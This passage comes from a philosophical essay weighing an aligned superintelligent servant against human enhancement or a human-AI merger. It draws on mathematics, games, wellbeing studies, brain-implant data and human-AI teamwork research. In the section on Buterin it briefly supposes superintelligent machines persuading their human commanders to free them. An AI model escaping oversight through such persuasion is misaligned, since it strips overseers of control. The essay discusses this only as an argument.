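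The declaration treats solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A person solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. A machine can produce the solution without anyone going through this process. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems, far more than any community could absorb at its usual speed.

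Part of the complaint would not apply to Joan. The medallists object to rushed announcements, missing credit and companies whose aims differ from their own, but an aligned servant would avoid all of these and ask first. The remaining objection is that people learn by doing work that a machine could do for them. The medallists often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and a respondent quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) called using AI to "crank out papers" during a PhD a good way to learn nothing.

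Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gives a good example of such learning in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between successive cubes, hoping to see why no gap is itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that taking gaps of *n*th powers *n* times always leaves the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when a teacher later covered the topic, he understood it much better because he had found it himself. He would have missed that understanding if a servant had given him a proof.

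Gowers nevertheless disagrees with the declaration about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. If he is right about them, better explanations of machine proofs would restore only part of what they have lost, because reading a solution is a poor substitute for the pleasure of finding one. An essay in Boston Review recalls that the mathematician Pierre Deligne, who did sign the declaration, once explained his choice of career by saying that "one could earn one's living by playing".

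Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less troubled. In his reply, one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully digested. He adds that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody mourns the skill now that satellites do it. But most people wanted longitude to reach port, which makes it like the cure for Joan's brother. The comparison doesn't show that people lose nothing when machines take over a pursuit they chose for its own sake.

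Mathematicians may not even keep the work of interpretation. According to the declaration, AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without people to develop them and fit them into the rest of mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will also be better than people at finding conjectures and insightful definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls this forecast irresponsible and replies that proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics. But Tsimerman's forecast covers more than proofs. Given this year's developments, it would be unwise to make the value of human mathematics depend on machines remaining poor at insight. It is safer to claim that human understanding matters even when a machine understands more.

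Mathematicians also can't keep the field to themselves just by persuading the companies to hold back. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that anyone with access to the models can aim them at famous problems, whether or not others approve. This is Zubon's difficulty on a smaller scale, since one impatient person can undo everyone else's restraint.

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they don't want to automate everything, which they call "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". They write that a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing. The same plan has an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals. Deciding what is worth doing is a form of agency, and Nozick later counted free choice among the things a tank would take from us. But someone who only decides is still using a result machine. A superintelligence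 might well be better at deciding too, in which case people would keep the role only because others thought they should have it.

### Acting, being needed and understanding

If Joan would miss doing things herself, the servant can leave some for her to do. She could go on surveying, or build a garden wall with no help. Holding back does little harm when she alone has to live with the wall, but a great deal when someone else is waiting for a cure. The servant also has to really hold back, because if it would make up any shortfall, her effort makes no more difference than the $999,750 did. She doesn't have to become cleverer to do these things herself, since an ordinary bricklayer acts just as fully as a brilliant one.

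A servant's restraint helps Joan less if she wants others to need her, because she would know that the servant could have done the job. One of Yudkowsky's commenters, citing Adam Smith, argued that people might remain useful to the Minds, since even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade. Another replied that this fails if the resources that support a person could instead support another Mind, which might make a thousand widgets to the person's one. Joan would be supported anyway, so her one widget would be a gain, but nobody would depend on it. Becoming the machine's equal would not make her needed either, because the machine could still do any job she could. Her brother, though, may want her to visit because she is his sister, and a wittier visitor could not replace her.

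Yudkowsky also mentions giving human-level minds a different emotional makeup, so that they would not feel overshadowed by greater minds. This would remove the feeling without making them needed. Anyone who thinks being needed is good in itself, and not just pleasant, will see the change as similar to Nozick's experience machine, in which a person floats in a tank and only seems to be living the life they want.

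If she would miss understanding, she needs a teacher, and sometimes one who will keep quiet while she plays with the cubes. If the subject is too hard for any human brain, she has to become more intelligent to understand it. But Bostrom and Walker already gave her that reason, and it depends on a greater mind being worth having. The complaint about agency is mostly a reason for the servant to do less.

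This argument supports growth directly when Joan wants to act on something beyond her understanding. Living by her own strength requires some grasp of how her actions lead to consequences. She has that with a garden wall. If she wants a say in what people do with the galaxy, the servant can't give her that grasp by holding back, and she would be voting on summaries it wrote.

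## The case that good service is enough

Someone who advises Joan to accept the superintelligence's care can concede that she will never have an informed say in what happens to the galaxy. Nobody has had one so far, and plenty of people have lived well. The position depends on only two claims: that a life under good care can be a good life, and that Joan has no duty to exchange it for a better one. She also loses little by waiting, because she can still grow after another century as a human, but may be unable to become human again once she has grown.

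### Pleasure and wishes

If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, intelligence matters only as a source of pleasure. Joan doesn't have to be clever to enjoy a hot bath. A superintelligence could learn what she enjoys, remove what hurts her, and treat whatever wakes her at four in the morning to worry about money. If the human brain limits how much pleasure she can feel, the superintelligence might raise that limit without changing her reasoning.

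Growth might still offer more pleasure, but it may also be riskier. Suppose there is a one in five chance that Joan would not survive it as herself. A hedonist who multiplies pleasures by their probabilities would then choose growth only if the greater mind's life contained at least 1.25 times as much pleasure as the served life, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. That is a modest increase, but the greater mind may not feel more pleasure at all, and a servant that can increase Joan's pleasure directly doesn't need to enhance her intellect to do it.

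On a desire theory, a servant can satisfy most of Joan's desires, because most of them concern the world around her. She wants her brother to be well, his wife to be less tired, and the river to be clean enough to swim in. Growth would give her many new desires along with the power to satisfy them, but the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason not to count that as a gain. He imagined someone with a free lifetime supply of a drug that brings no pleasure but makes her wake each morning with a powerful desire for another dose. She satisfies a strong desire every day, but it is hard to believe that this makes her life better. By the same reasoning, satisfying a posthuman's desires would benefit Joan only if she already wants to have such desires.

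If a person wants above all to understand a theory that is too hard for any human brain, a desire theorist should advise her to become more intelligent. A superintelligent servant could instead persuade her to stop wanting to understand it, but if creating a desire in order to satisfy it does her no good, then removing one because it is hard to satisfy does her no good either. On this theory, service is therefore enough for a person who does not want a greater mind. That may well be most people, though nobody has yet faced the choice.

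### The Grasshopper's utopia

None of this will persuade critics who think a good life must contain activity and achievement. The best-known answer is that people can set themselves challenges. It comes from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works.

In The Grasshopper, Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry her ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make her hit it with a club from 300 metres away, because without them there would be no golf. Suits's full definition has four parts: a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole, which he calls the prelusory goal; means that the rules permit; rules that forbid some more efficient means; and players who accept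 the rules because they make the activity possible. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits remarks that adding needless obstacles is irrational everywhere except in games, where it is essential.

Vossen (2020) reads the book as offering this definition mainly for what it implies about the ideal of existence. The Grasshopper imagines a utopia in which machines do all the work and people have whatever they need. Work requires shortages, charity requires people in trouble, and research requires unanswered questions, so all three disappear. Games remain, because they require only obstacles, and people can invent those. Two of Suits's utopians show that work and research can return as games. John Striver wants to build houses, although anyone can have a house for the asking, and William Seeker wants to discover truths that the computers already hold. Each is playing a game, because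 he gives up an efficient method for a harder one in order to do the thing himself. A mathematician who left a machine's proof unread and looked for her own would be playing a game too.

Suits didn't think everyone would be content with a life of games. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that such a life is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines.

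A defender of service has to say that these people are making a mistake, and there is a fair argument that they are. Being useful means helping with something else. A doctor cures patients so that they can get back to their lives, and if those lives consisted only of curing other people, it would be hard to say what all the curing was for. Some activities must therefore be worth doing even if they help with nothing else. This argument shows that usefulness can't be the only source of value, but a person might still need to be of some use, so it doesn't establish that these people are mistaken.

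### Danaher's two utopias

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar who writes on the philosophy of technology, has tried to turn Suits's idea into a plan. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) argues that paid work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hurry its end. But Danaher thinks automation outside work threatens human achievement. His chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) calls this a paradox of sorts. Machines good enough to free everyone from employment will probably also take over science and the relief of suffering, which many people hoped to pursue with their freedom.

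Danaher compares two solutions. In a cyborg utopia, people upgrade themselves, with implants or some closer union with their tools, so that they can keep contributing to discovery and to each other's welfare. He once favoured a version of this. In a virtual utopia, people leave those tasks to the machines and devote themselves to family, friends and games. In an interview with Carroll (2020), a physicist who hosts a podcast, Danaher explained that by "virtual" he means any structured activity whose rules people choose for themselves, on a computer or off it. The skills and friendships it produces are real, and people know what they are doing, unlike those in Nozick's experience machine.

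Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, and several of his reasons are objections to upgrading. Upgraded people would be worth employing again, so they might end up back in the labour market they had just escaped. People would compete for implants as they now compete for degrees, and the rich would get them first. Upgraded people would depend on whoever controlled the hardware. The technology might also arrive too late or never.

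These are good reasons to be wary of a cyborg future run by companies in an economy like ours, but few of them apply to Joan. The superintelligence can build the technology and give it to anyone who asks, and nobody will hire her afterwards. She would depend on the machine, but no more than if she stayed as she was. To persuade her, Danaher will have to rely on his positive case for games.

That case starts with Danaher's argument that a craftsperson does something well for its own sake, and that money distorts this. A potter who would like to spend a month on a glaze has to sell mugs, but in a world of games she is free of that pressure and can take the month. Games can also supply much of what people now get from jobs, including mastery, recognition, and the chance to make life more enjoyable for the people they play with. They suit many different talents, and people can invent new games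 indefinitely. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of Danaher's book, adds agency, pluralism and stability to his reasons.

Danaher also adds a condition to Suits's definition: a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose. This makes the argument from craft harder to accept. Outside pressure distorts a craft, but it also gives people a reason to be accurate. When Joan surveys a boundary for a waiting builder, an error of ten centimetres may put a wall on a neighbour's land. If nobody will ever build there, she can be just as careful, but it is less clear why she should be. Danaher could reply that a chess blunder hurts nobody either, yet people lie awake over their blunders. In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, he draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that doing something difficult is an achievement and good in itself, whatever its purpose.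 If Hurka is right, an accurate survey has the same value as an achievement with or without the builder, provided it is equally hard.

Danaher acknowledged to Carroll that being the best at a game is a scarce good, and that people who care about it will go short of it, as they now go short of money.

### Goods that fit a human mind

Suits and Danaher show at most that a human being could find enough to do. The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further, arguing in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that a much greater mind might lose things worth having. He accepts some moderate enhancement, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as improvement to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He opposes radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels.

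Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Danaher's blog, traces the argument to a distinction that Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated with chess. Prize money is an external good of chess, because other activities could also produce it. Planning an attack is an internal good, because you can have it only by playing. A capacity can therefore be valuable both for the external goods it produces and for the internal goods it makes possible. Under what Agar calls the objective ideal, the more an enhancement increases a capacity, the more valuable it is. Under his anthropocentric ideal, which he thinks we should also use, a larger increase can be less valuable, because we may outgrow the activities whose internal goods we care about.

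Chess shows how this could happen. If Joan became a strong club player, she would find more in the game than she does now, and probably more still if she became a grandmaster. But a mind that could see at the first move how every line ends would have nothing to plan. It would win all its games but get little from them, as an adult gets little from noughts and crosses.

An obvious reply is that such a mind would play something harder. Agar answers that humans can't accurately imagine taking part in the activities of radically enhanced beings, and so are right to take little interest in them. This explains why Joan may not be drawn to those activities, but it doesn't show that they are less valuable or that she would miss chess once she had them. A five-year-old who loves noughts and crosses can't imagine playing the Sicilian Defence, and yet loses little by moving on to chess. Agar shows that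 Joan can reasonably stay as she is, which is all a defender of service needs, but I doubt he gives her a reason to think that growing would be a mistake.

His argument covers only internal goods, as Danaher points out in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* (2014). People might still want radical enhancement for its external goods, and would put up with a duller game of chess if it meant curing Parkinson's disease. This gap matters less for Joan than for us, because the superintelligence will find the cure, so she doesn't have to make that sacrifice.

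### Lottery winners, pensioners and chess players

No one has lived in what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, where human effort isn't needed for anything. But some people have received a great deal they didn't earn, some have stopped being expected to work, and some have kept up a pursuit after machines surpassed them at it.

The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied the first group. In 2016 they surveyed 3,334 people who had taken part in two Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. Because chance decides who wins, comparing large winners with the rest is close to an experiment. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, even ten years or more after the win, and most still had a good part of the money. They also rated themselves slightly happier,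 but the difference was small enough to be chance. They were no more satisfied than other people with their health, friends and family.

This is evidence against the idea that unearned wealth ruins people. It is little evidence about life without work, because the winners mostly kept working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players and found that a prize of a million kronor, roughly $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. On those figures, 1.5 million kronor is seven or eight years' average earnings, which makes an ordinary life more comfortable.

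Retirement comes closer to Joan's position. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses an annual German survey of the same people to compare about 2,100 who retired from a job with 696 who had been unemployed for a long time when they retired. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction among those leaving jobs stayed at 7.2. Among the unemployed it rose from 6.1 to 6.5, although they had no more free time than before and their incomes changed little. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any longer. With other differences held constant, the gain was clear for men, but for women only among those who had also been unemployed earlier in life.

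Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel (2019), in *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed*, found a similar rise among people in 12 European countries, and describe it mainly as catching up with those who had retired from work. So some of the misery of being without work seems to come from the social expectation that people work. In Joan's world that expectation would presumably disappear for everyone. But these pensioners were mostly at an age when their society regards rest as earned, and they could still be useful to their grandchildren or neighbours. Their experience suggests that people can do without a job, but it doesn't show whether they can do without being useful to anyone.

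Hetschko and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good over a day as people with jobs, but were much less satisfied with their lives. They were sadder than employed people when doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. In the lottery results, too, the money improved people's judgement of their lives more clearly than their happiness. A hedonist can take comfort that people without jobs may feel fine. But these findings also suggest that wealth alone would add little to Joan's pleasure, and that the servant would have to work on her moods, health or company.

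Chess gives the best evidence about how people respond when machines surpass them. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and the best programs have long been stronger than any human player, but people have kept playing. ChessBase's *Historical chess statistics (1)* counts 15,139 internationally rated players in 1993, and Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, counts 502,209 on the main list. Most of that growth isn't reliable evidence that more people play, because only strong players could get a rating in 1993. The number of grandmasters is a better comparison, and it more than tripled, from 524 to over 1,700.

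Online play has grown faster still. Chess.com had 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026), passed 250 million early this year. Many accounts are idle, but *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million users a day in the first quarter of 2026. *State of Chess* (2026) reports 23 million games on one day in February, excluding games against computers. Star players, documentaries and cheap phones explain much of this growth, and engines may have helped by making chess easier to learn. The figures show that a pursuit can thrive for decades after machines have surpassed everyone who takes part, though not that people enjoy chess more because machines are better at it.

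Suits would not have been surprised, because nobody ever needed a checkmate, and a machine that produces them more efficiently takes nothing from the players as long as they agree not to use it. This makes chess an easy case. The mathematicians who protested in September thought of their work as more than a game, and they would have to change their minds about that before they could go on as chess players do. Chess is also an easy case because its players can be useful in the rest of their lives, like a dentist who treats patients all day and plays in the evening.

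### A pet's life

Even if the games are good and the people happy, many readers will feel that the arrangement is somewhat humiliating. Buterin used the word "pets", and so do readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten in comments on a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. One commenter describes the humans of Banks's Culture as "cherished pets who lead fulfilling lives" and have almost no effect on anything important. Another says that they are like small children, with as much agency as they can handle until the machine steps in to keep them from getting hurt or upset.

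Dependence is not humiliating in itself. A child depends on her parents for everything, and a patient under anaesthetic depends on people whose work she may not understand. Citizens rely on water engineers and judges they have never met. We don't think any of them has lost their dignity, and we would think badly of someone who thought they had.

A critic can answer that each of them has something Joan lacks: the child will grow up, the patient will wake, and the citizen does some work that the engineers and judges depend on in turn. But a person needs none of these to be more than a pet. A man with a severe disability may need others to wash and feed him all his life, with no prospect of recovery and nothing to offer in trade, and calling him a pet would be an insult because it would be false. His carers are supposed to act for his sake, ask him what he wants, and stop when he says no.

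A dog's owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds, and when the vet should put it down. Even if the owner decides lovingly, the dog has no right to refuse. So whether Joan would be a pet depends more on who makes the final decisions about her life than on how much cleverer the superintelligence is. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter compares a well-behaved superintelligence to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who is far more intelligent than his employer, Bertie Wooster. Readers don't see Bertie as a pet, because he can dismiss Jeeves. But Jeeves usually gets his way, and he tends to get rid of any of Bertie's clothes he disapproves of. Joan would need rights she could use against a servant who is better than she is at getting its way, and those are much harder to arrange than good care.

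Becoming more intelligent would help her use those rights but would not give them to her. Wealthy Romans owned Greek tutors who knew far more than their owners did, but that knowledge did not make the tutors free.

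## The case for merging with AI

If Joan and her servant became one mind, as advocates of merger propose, she would not need rights against the servant, because no separate, greater mind would be left to decide things for her. She would also have a superintelligence's abilities without first developing her own.

### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin makes the case for merging with AI in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He first argues that someone will eventually build a superintelligence, because only a very powerful world government could stop every small group from trying. Such an AI might think a thousand times faster than people, and no group of people using tools by hand could keep up with it.

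People might still try to stay in command, as they do in Star Trek, where the ships' computers take orders from ordinary humans. Buterin thinks this could not last, because commanders who know less and think more slowly than their machines would lose to rivals who let the machines decide. The machines might also talk people into freeing them. He compares this to an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that the adult, given enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

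Buterin finds that people don't trust any single organisation with the power that would come from building the first superintelligence, even though this might prevent a race. In nine small polls on social media, he asked whether people would rather let one body have advanced AI to itself for ten years or make everybody wait ten years. In all nine, most respondents chose to wait, whichever body was proposed.

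The opposite plan is to have many AIs of similar strength, so that none can dominate. Buterin doubts that such a balance would hold, partly because of his experience with Ethereum, which runs on several competing programs. The community had to work deliberately to bring the share of the most popular one down from above 70% to below 45%, and an AI that can improve itself might pull ahead much faster. The same worry came up in his interview with 80,000 Hours, as the question of whether AIs would stay close in ability if the first to find one improvement could use it to find all the others. Buterin adds that even if the balance did hold, people would still be pets.

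Buterin therefore proposes to bring people and machines together in stages. The first is software in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. The second is brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it, and could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biologists might then improve the brain itself, and eventually people might upload their minds. He also expects this path to be safer, because people who give a system feedback at every step have less reason to leave the planning to an AI whose aims might be wrong.

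Much of this argument concerns competition, which Joan may not have to worry about. If an aligned superintelligence can stop dangerous rivals, she doesn't need to keep pace with anyone. That leaves the worry about becoming a pet, but Buterin's own example weakens his case. The child signs the paper because she can't see through an adult's arguments, and a faster connection to the adult's brain would only let her hear them sooner. The child will be safe if she grows up, or if the adult doesn't want her signature.

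### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted a merger for decades, cares more about growth than about safety. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots to connect the outer layers of the brain to remote computers during the 2030s. He thinks this will make human intelligence millions of times greater by about 2045. In his earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the artificial part of each mind to become far more capable than the biological part.

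Elon Musk's reason is closer to self-defence. Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* describes his view that people should become cyborgs so that a future AI doesn't wipe them out. In July 2020 he gave the mission statement of Neuralink, his brain implant company, as "If you can't beat em, join em". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a milder case that people need a "fusion of man and machine" to keep a collective grasp on the world.

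Altman argued in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, that the merge had already begun. Phones tell us what to do, he wrote, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. These are odd examples for an advocate, since in each the machine gains influence over a person who gets little in return. Altman also complained of becoming addicted to the internet. He still called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.

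Altman said that a merge might involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. If friendship counts, Joan could merge with her AI servant by talking to it every evening. Merging is a separate option from being served only if it requires more than friendship, and most of its advocates have brain implants in mind.

### Implants at the end of 2026

All three men now have ties to companies working on brain-computer interfaces. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported that Altman's start-up had reached a valuation of $850 million by August 2025, before it had fully launched. OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026, which the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) cites as a reason to read Altman's prediction as a pitch to investors. Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley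 startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which plans an interface that would use inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery.

Neuralink is much further along. It had 21 trial participants in January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). They are patients, not people trying to become superintelligent. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and a planned study for people with severe vision loss.

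Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so someone who picks the right square from a grid of 1,024 once a second communicates at 10 bits per second. In 2017, the best of three volunteers with brain implants in a Stanford study reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's record is now 11.32, according to Jin's (2026) *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*. Most people using an ordinary mouse reach 8 to 10.

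Neuralink has also made its implants easier to use. Participants have used them for more than 50,000 hours in total, and the company trained an AI model on the recordings. Jin writes that the software that interprets the signals can now keep working for weeks instead of days, and that some participants now calibrate for ten minutes a week, down from ten minutes a day.

Speech implants have advanced too. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with the nerve disease ALS who has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for two years. The implant turns his attempts to speak into words with 99% accuracy, and he works full time. In October Neuralink announced that one participant in its speech study had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (IT之家,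 2026) points out that the company did not describe the test or show whether the result lasts.

These devices restore abilities that people lost to illness or injury. They are weaker evidence that an implant could take a healthy person far beyond the usual human range. After Neuralink's second operation, Musk predicted that implants would beat the record rate by orders of magnitude within years. The record has roughly tripled since 2017, and people with paralysis can now work about as fast as someone using a mouse by hand, or slightly faster.

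### Ten bits a second

People may be slowed down more by their thinking than by their hands. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected nearly a century of measurements of people typing, remembering and making decisions. Their main finding, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, is that human thought runs at about 10 bits a second, with most estimates between 5 and 20. The senses take in around a billion bits a second. Meister thinks Musk could not communicate with a computer any faster through an implant than over the telephone.

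*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the figure measures how fast a person makes choices that affect the result, and leaves out the complicated work muscles and nerves do to carry them out. When Joan types, choosing a different key changes the text and so counts as information, while pressing the same key harder does not. More electrodes can help a computer detect her choices with fewer errors, but they don't help her make the next choice sooner.

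Neuralink's speech result of 75 words a minute is consistent with this. That is 1.25 words a second, or 7.5 bits a second if a word has about six characters, counting the space, and each character of English carries about one bit.

Some researchers dispute the number. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study of 17 languages in which speech carried about 39 bits a second, in fast and slow languages alike. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts a limit of under 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Paradromics reports that its device can pass more than 200 bits a second, but that test measures the device's capacity rather than how much a person can express. Whether the true limit is 10 or 50 makes little difference to Joan, because either rate is tiny compared with that of a machine that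 thinks a thousand times faster than she does.

A better reply for advocates is that two parts of one mind don't need to send each other messages. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and neither half has to put its contribution into words for the other. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister's limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. An AI might connect to Joan's brain at that unconscious level, so that answers occurred to her as memories do now. Jiang grants that ideas may flow through the brain faster than behaviour reveals, and that only experiments can settle how fast.

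Whether a superintelligence's answers would be Joan's own thoughts depends on what counts as part of her mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him and believes what he reads there without checking. By that standard, a superintelligence could become part of Joan's mind, provided she believed whatever it told her.

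But Otto wrote his notebook himself, and Joan would not have written what the superintelligence supplies. Jiang argues that a brain signal becomes something a person has expressed only once she recognises and authorises it. If Joan has to recognise and authorise each thought, the merged mind can go no faster than she can. It can run at full speed only if she stops, but then a stronger mind decides what she believes, which was the pets worry.

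In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes how merging with AI might feel. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals into text, and predicts that AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you". In a scene set in 2027, a headband picks up a researcher's thoughts and an AI acts on them every ten seconds. While making coffee, the researcher briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate. The AI works out that a newer version of a chart might be useful for the conversation and starts a program to make one. This would be very convenient, but an attentive human servant could anticipate the same need without a headband.

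### When one partner is a thousand times faster

Suppose Joan and the AI share a project that would take her 1,000 hours alone. The AI does its part a thousand times faster than she could. Each has to wait for the other's results, so the project takes the time she spends on her part plus the time the AI spends on its part.

| Share of the work Joan keeps | Her hours | The AI's hours | Total hours | Speed-up |
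|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | 100.9 | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.999 | 2.0 | 500 times |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 times |

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If Joan keeps a tenth of the work, she accounts for 99% of the time it takes, so a faster AI would hardly help. Even an infinitely fast AI could not finish the project more than ten times faster than Joan would alone. To get half the benefit of the AI's speed, she has to give up all but a thousandth of the work. She therefore either slows the merged mind down or contributes very little to it.

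Some work can go on in parallel, so the AI need not always wait for Joan, which could reduce the delay. She also might not mind waiting. If nobody is competing with her and her brother has already had his treatment, a garden that takes 101 hours to design may be better than one that takes an hour. But Buterin can't argue that the delay doesn't matter, because he recommends merger as a way for people to keep up.

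Advocates can also say that a small share of the work may be the share that matters. A judge who spends a minute passing sentence has more effect on the prisoner than a clerk who spends a week on the files. Ten bits a second is enough for choosing between two sites for a bridge. Joan could spend her one hour in a thousand setting the goals and leave the engineering to the AI.

But a good judge can read the files and would notice if the clerk had left something out. Joan could check some of a human engineer's work on the bridge. If the project were settling another solar system, she would be back to voting on the AI's summaries. She would have the last word, but she could already have that with a well-behaved servant.

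### What happened when people and AI worked together

Experiments on teams of people and AI test part of Buterin's hope, that human feedback will improve a machine's decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

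The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one task, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another task, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Teams also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creative work.

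Those AI systems are now old, and the averages are a poor guide to how a particular team would do today, but the pattern is more useful. As AI improves, more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews, with the person as the weaker partner. Chess was an early example. Garry Kasparov recounts that in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They won because they were good at directing their programs and comparing the results. That skill helps less once programs rarely make mistakes that a person could catch.

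An advocate might answer that the people in these experiments used a screen, and that a direct link to the brain would let them work with the AI more smoothly. Such a link might well save time, but the people who overruled the AI about hotel reviews had no trouble reading its answers. They couldn't tell when it was right. A faster link wouldn't help with that unless it also improved their judgement, and an implant that improved Joan's judgement would be an enhancement.

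### Whether merger is a third option

Some critics think merging would be a loss even if it succeeded. In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction": our species dying out, and our species dying out without leaving successors. Torres criticises those who worry only about the second. If everyone merged with AI and the biological parts gradually fell out of use, humanity would be extinct in the first sense, however impressive its successors were. This resembles the bootloader outcome that Altman hoped a merge would prevent.

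Advocates can reply that nobody has to die. If every person who merges lives on as the merged mind, the species might end much as childhood does, with the same individuals still there afterwards. This reply works only if people remain the same individuals after merging, and the philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that merging with AI could end the person. It also doesn't answer the concern of anyone who values the species itself and not just its members.

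Even if Joan survives the merger, one can ask what it has done for her that growth or service would not. Suppose that after ten years somebody switches off the link for a week. She might be the same as she was before the merger, with slower access to facts and nobody to run the house, while the AI finishes their joint projects with the same results. In that case the AI was a servant all along, although one with unusually good access to her wishes. Or she might find that she can no longer follow her own plans or understand a proof she understood the day before. She would then have lost part of her mind, as people do after a stroke, which suggests that the merger had made her greater.

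In the early stages the answer could fall between these. An implant might let Joan feel the slope of a field as she feels the position of her hand, or recall any map she has seen. The AI would do some of the work and she would do the rest, understanding most of what it contributed and correcting its mistakes. This is an attractive alternative to both of her offers, and it is fairly close to the moderate enhancement that Agar accepts.

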